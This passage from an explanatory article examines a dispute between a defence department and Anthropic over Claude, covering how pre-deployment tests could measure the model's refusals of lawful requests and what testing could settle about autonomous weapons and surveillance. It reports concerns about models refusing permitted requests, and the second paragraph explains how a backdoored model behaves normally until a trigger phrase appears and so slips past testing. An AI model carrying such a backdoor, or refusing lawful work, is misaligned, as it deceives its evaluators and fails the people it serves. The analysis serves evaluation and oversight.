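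The department could have learned a good deal about refusals from the pre-deployment tests. If the model refused none of 3,000 realistic, lawful requests, the 3/n rule would still allow up to ten refusals a day at 10,000 requests a day, so the evaluators would need more prompts on the subjects where a refusal would do the most harm. A deployed model also cannot change by itself. Anthropic has to train a replacement, and the department can run the same 3,000 requests on it before accepting it.

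The tests are much weaker at detecting deliberate sabotage. Michael's memorandum mentioned hidden "backdoors", and at a hearing in July government lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department could not evaluate them like hardware. Their concern was valid because a saboteur could train a model to behave normally until a prompt contains a particular phrase, and 3,000 prompts without that phrase would not reveal the backdoor.

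But the department conceded in court that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining argument was that it distrusted the company. The administrative record contained no discussion of the department's ability to test each version, or explanation of why testing would fail to reveal hidden biases or a gradual change in behaviour.

### What a test could have settled

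One of the two disagreements in the dispute was about what Claude can do reliably, and evidence would have helped to settle it. To test the claim about autonomous weapons, a panel of officers and lawyers could have decided which targets in a set of simulated scenes were lawful. The two sides could then have shown the scenes to Claude and to trained crews and compared their mistakes. They would have needed about 30,000 independent scenes without a wrongful attack to show a rate below one in 10,000. An enemy would also look for scenes that fool the model, so combat would produce more errors than the simulation. Still, such a test might have shown quickly that Claude was far worse than the crews, or that it was closer to them than Anthropic supposed. The court's summary of Amodei's emails gives no error rates for either use.

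Part of the argument about surveillance was also testable. Evaluators could give Claude files that mention both foreign suspects and invented Americans, ask it to report on the suspects, and count how many of the Americans it includes without a good reason.

The other disagreement was about what anyone may use Claude for, and no test result could have settled it. Better performance would strengthen the objection to mass surveillance, because a model that profiles millions of people without error is a more powerful tool for watching them. The department's main principle didn't depend on test results either, because Hegseth would have objected to a supplier that claimed the right to forbid a lawful request even if Claude had never refused one.

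Anthropic's statement suggests how a contract might treat the two exceptions differently. The company said that "today" AI systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, so that exception could in principle expire when a model passes a test both sides have agreed on. The department would know what evidence could remove the limit, and Anthropic would not have to license a use it believed unsafe. No such test applies to an exception for surveillance. Congress could settle that exception by changing what surveillance is lawful, which would also bind OpenAI and every other supplier. Until then, a developer that objects can only try to negotiate the limit or decline to sell, and after the September ruling it has to consider that the department may respond with a designation.
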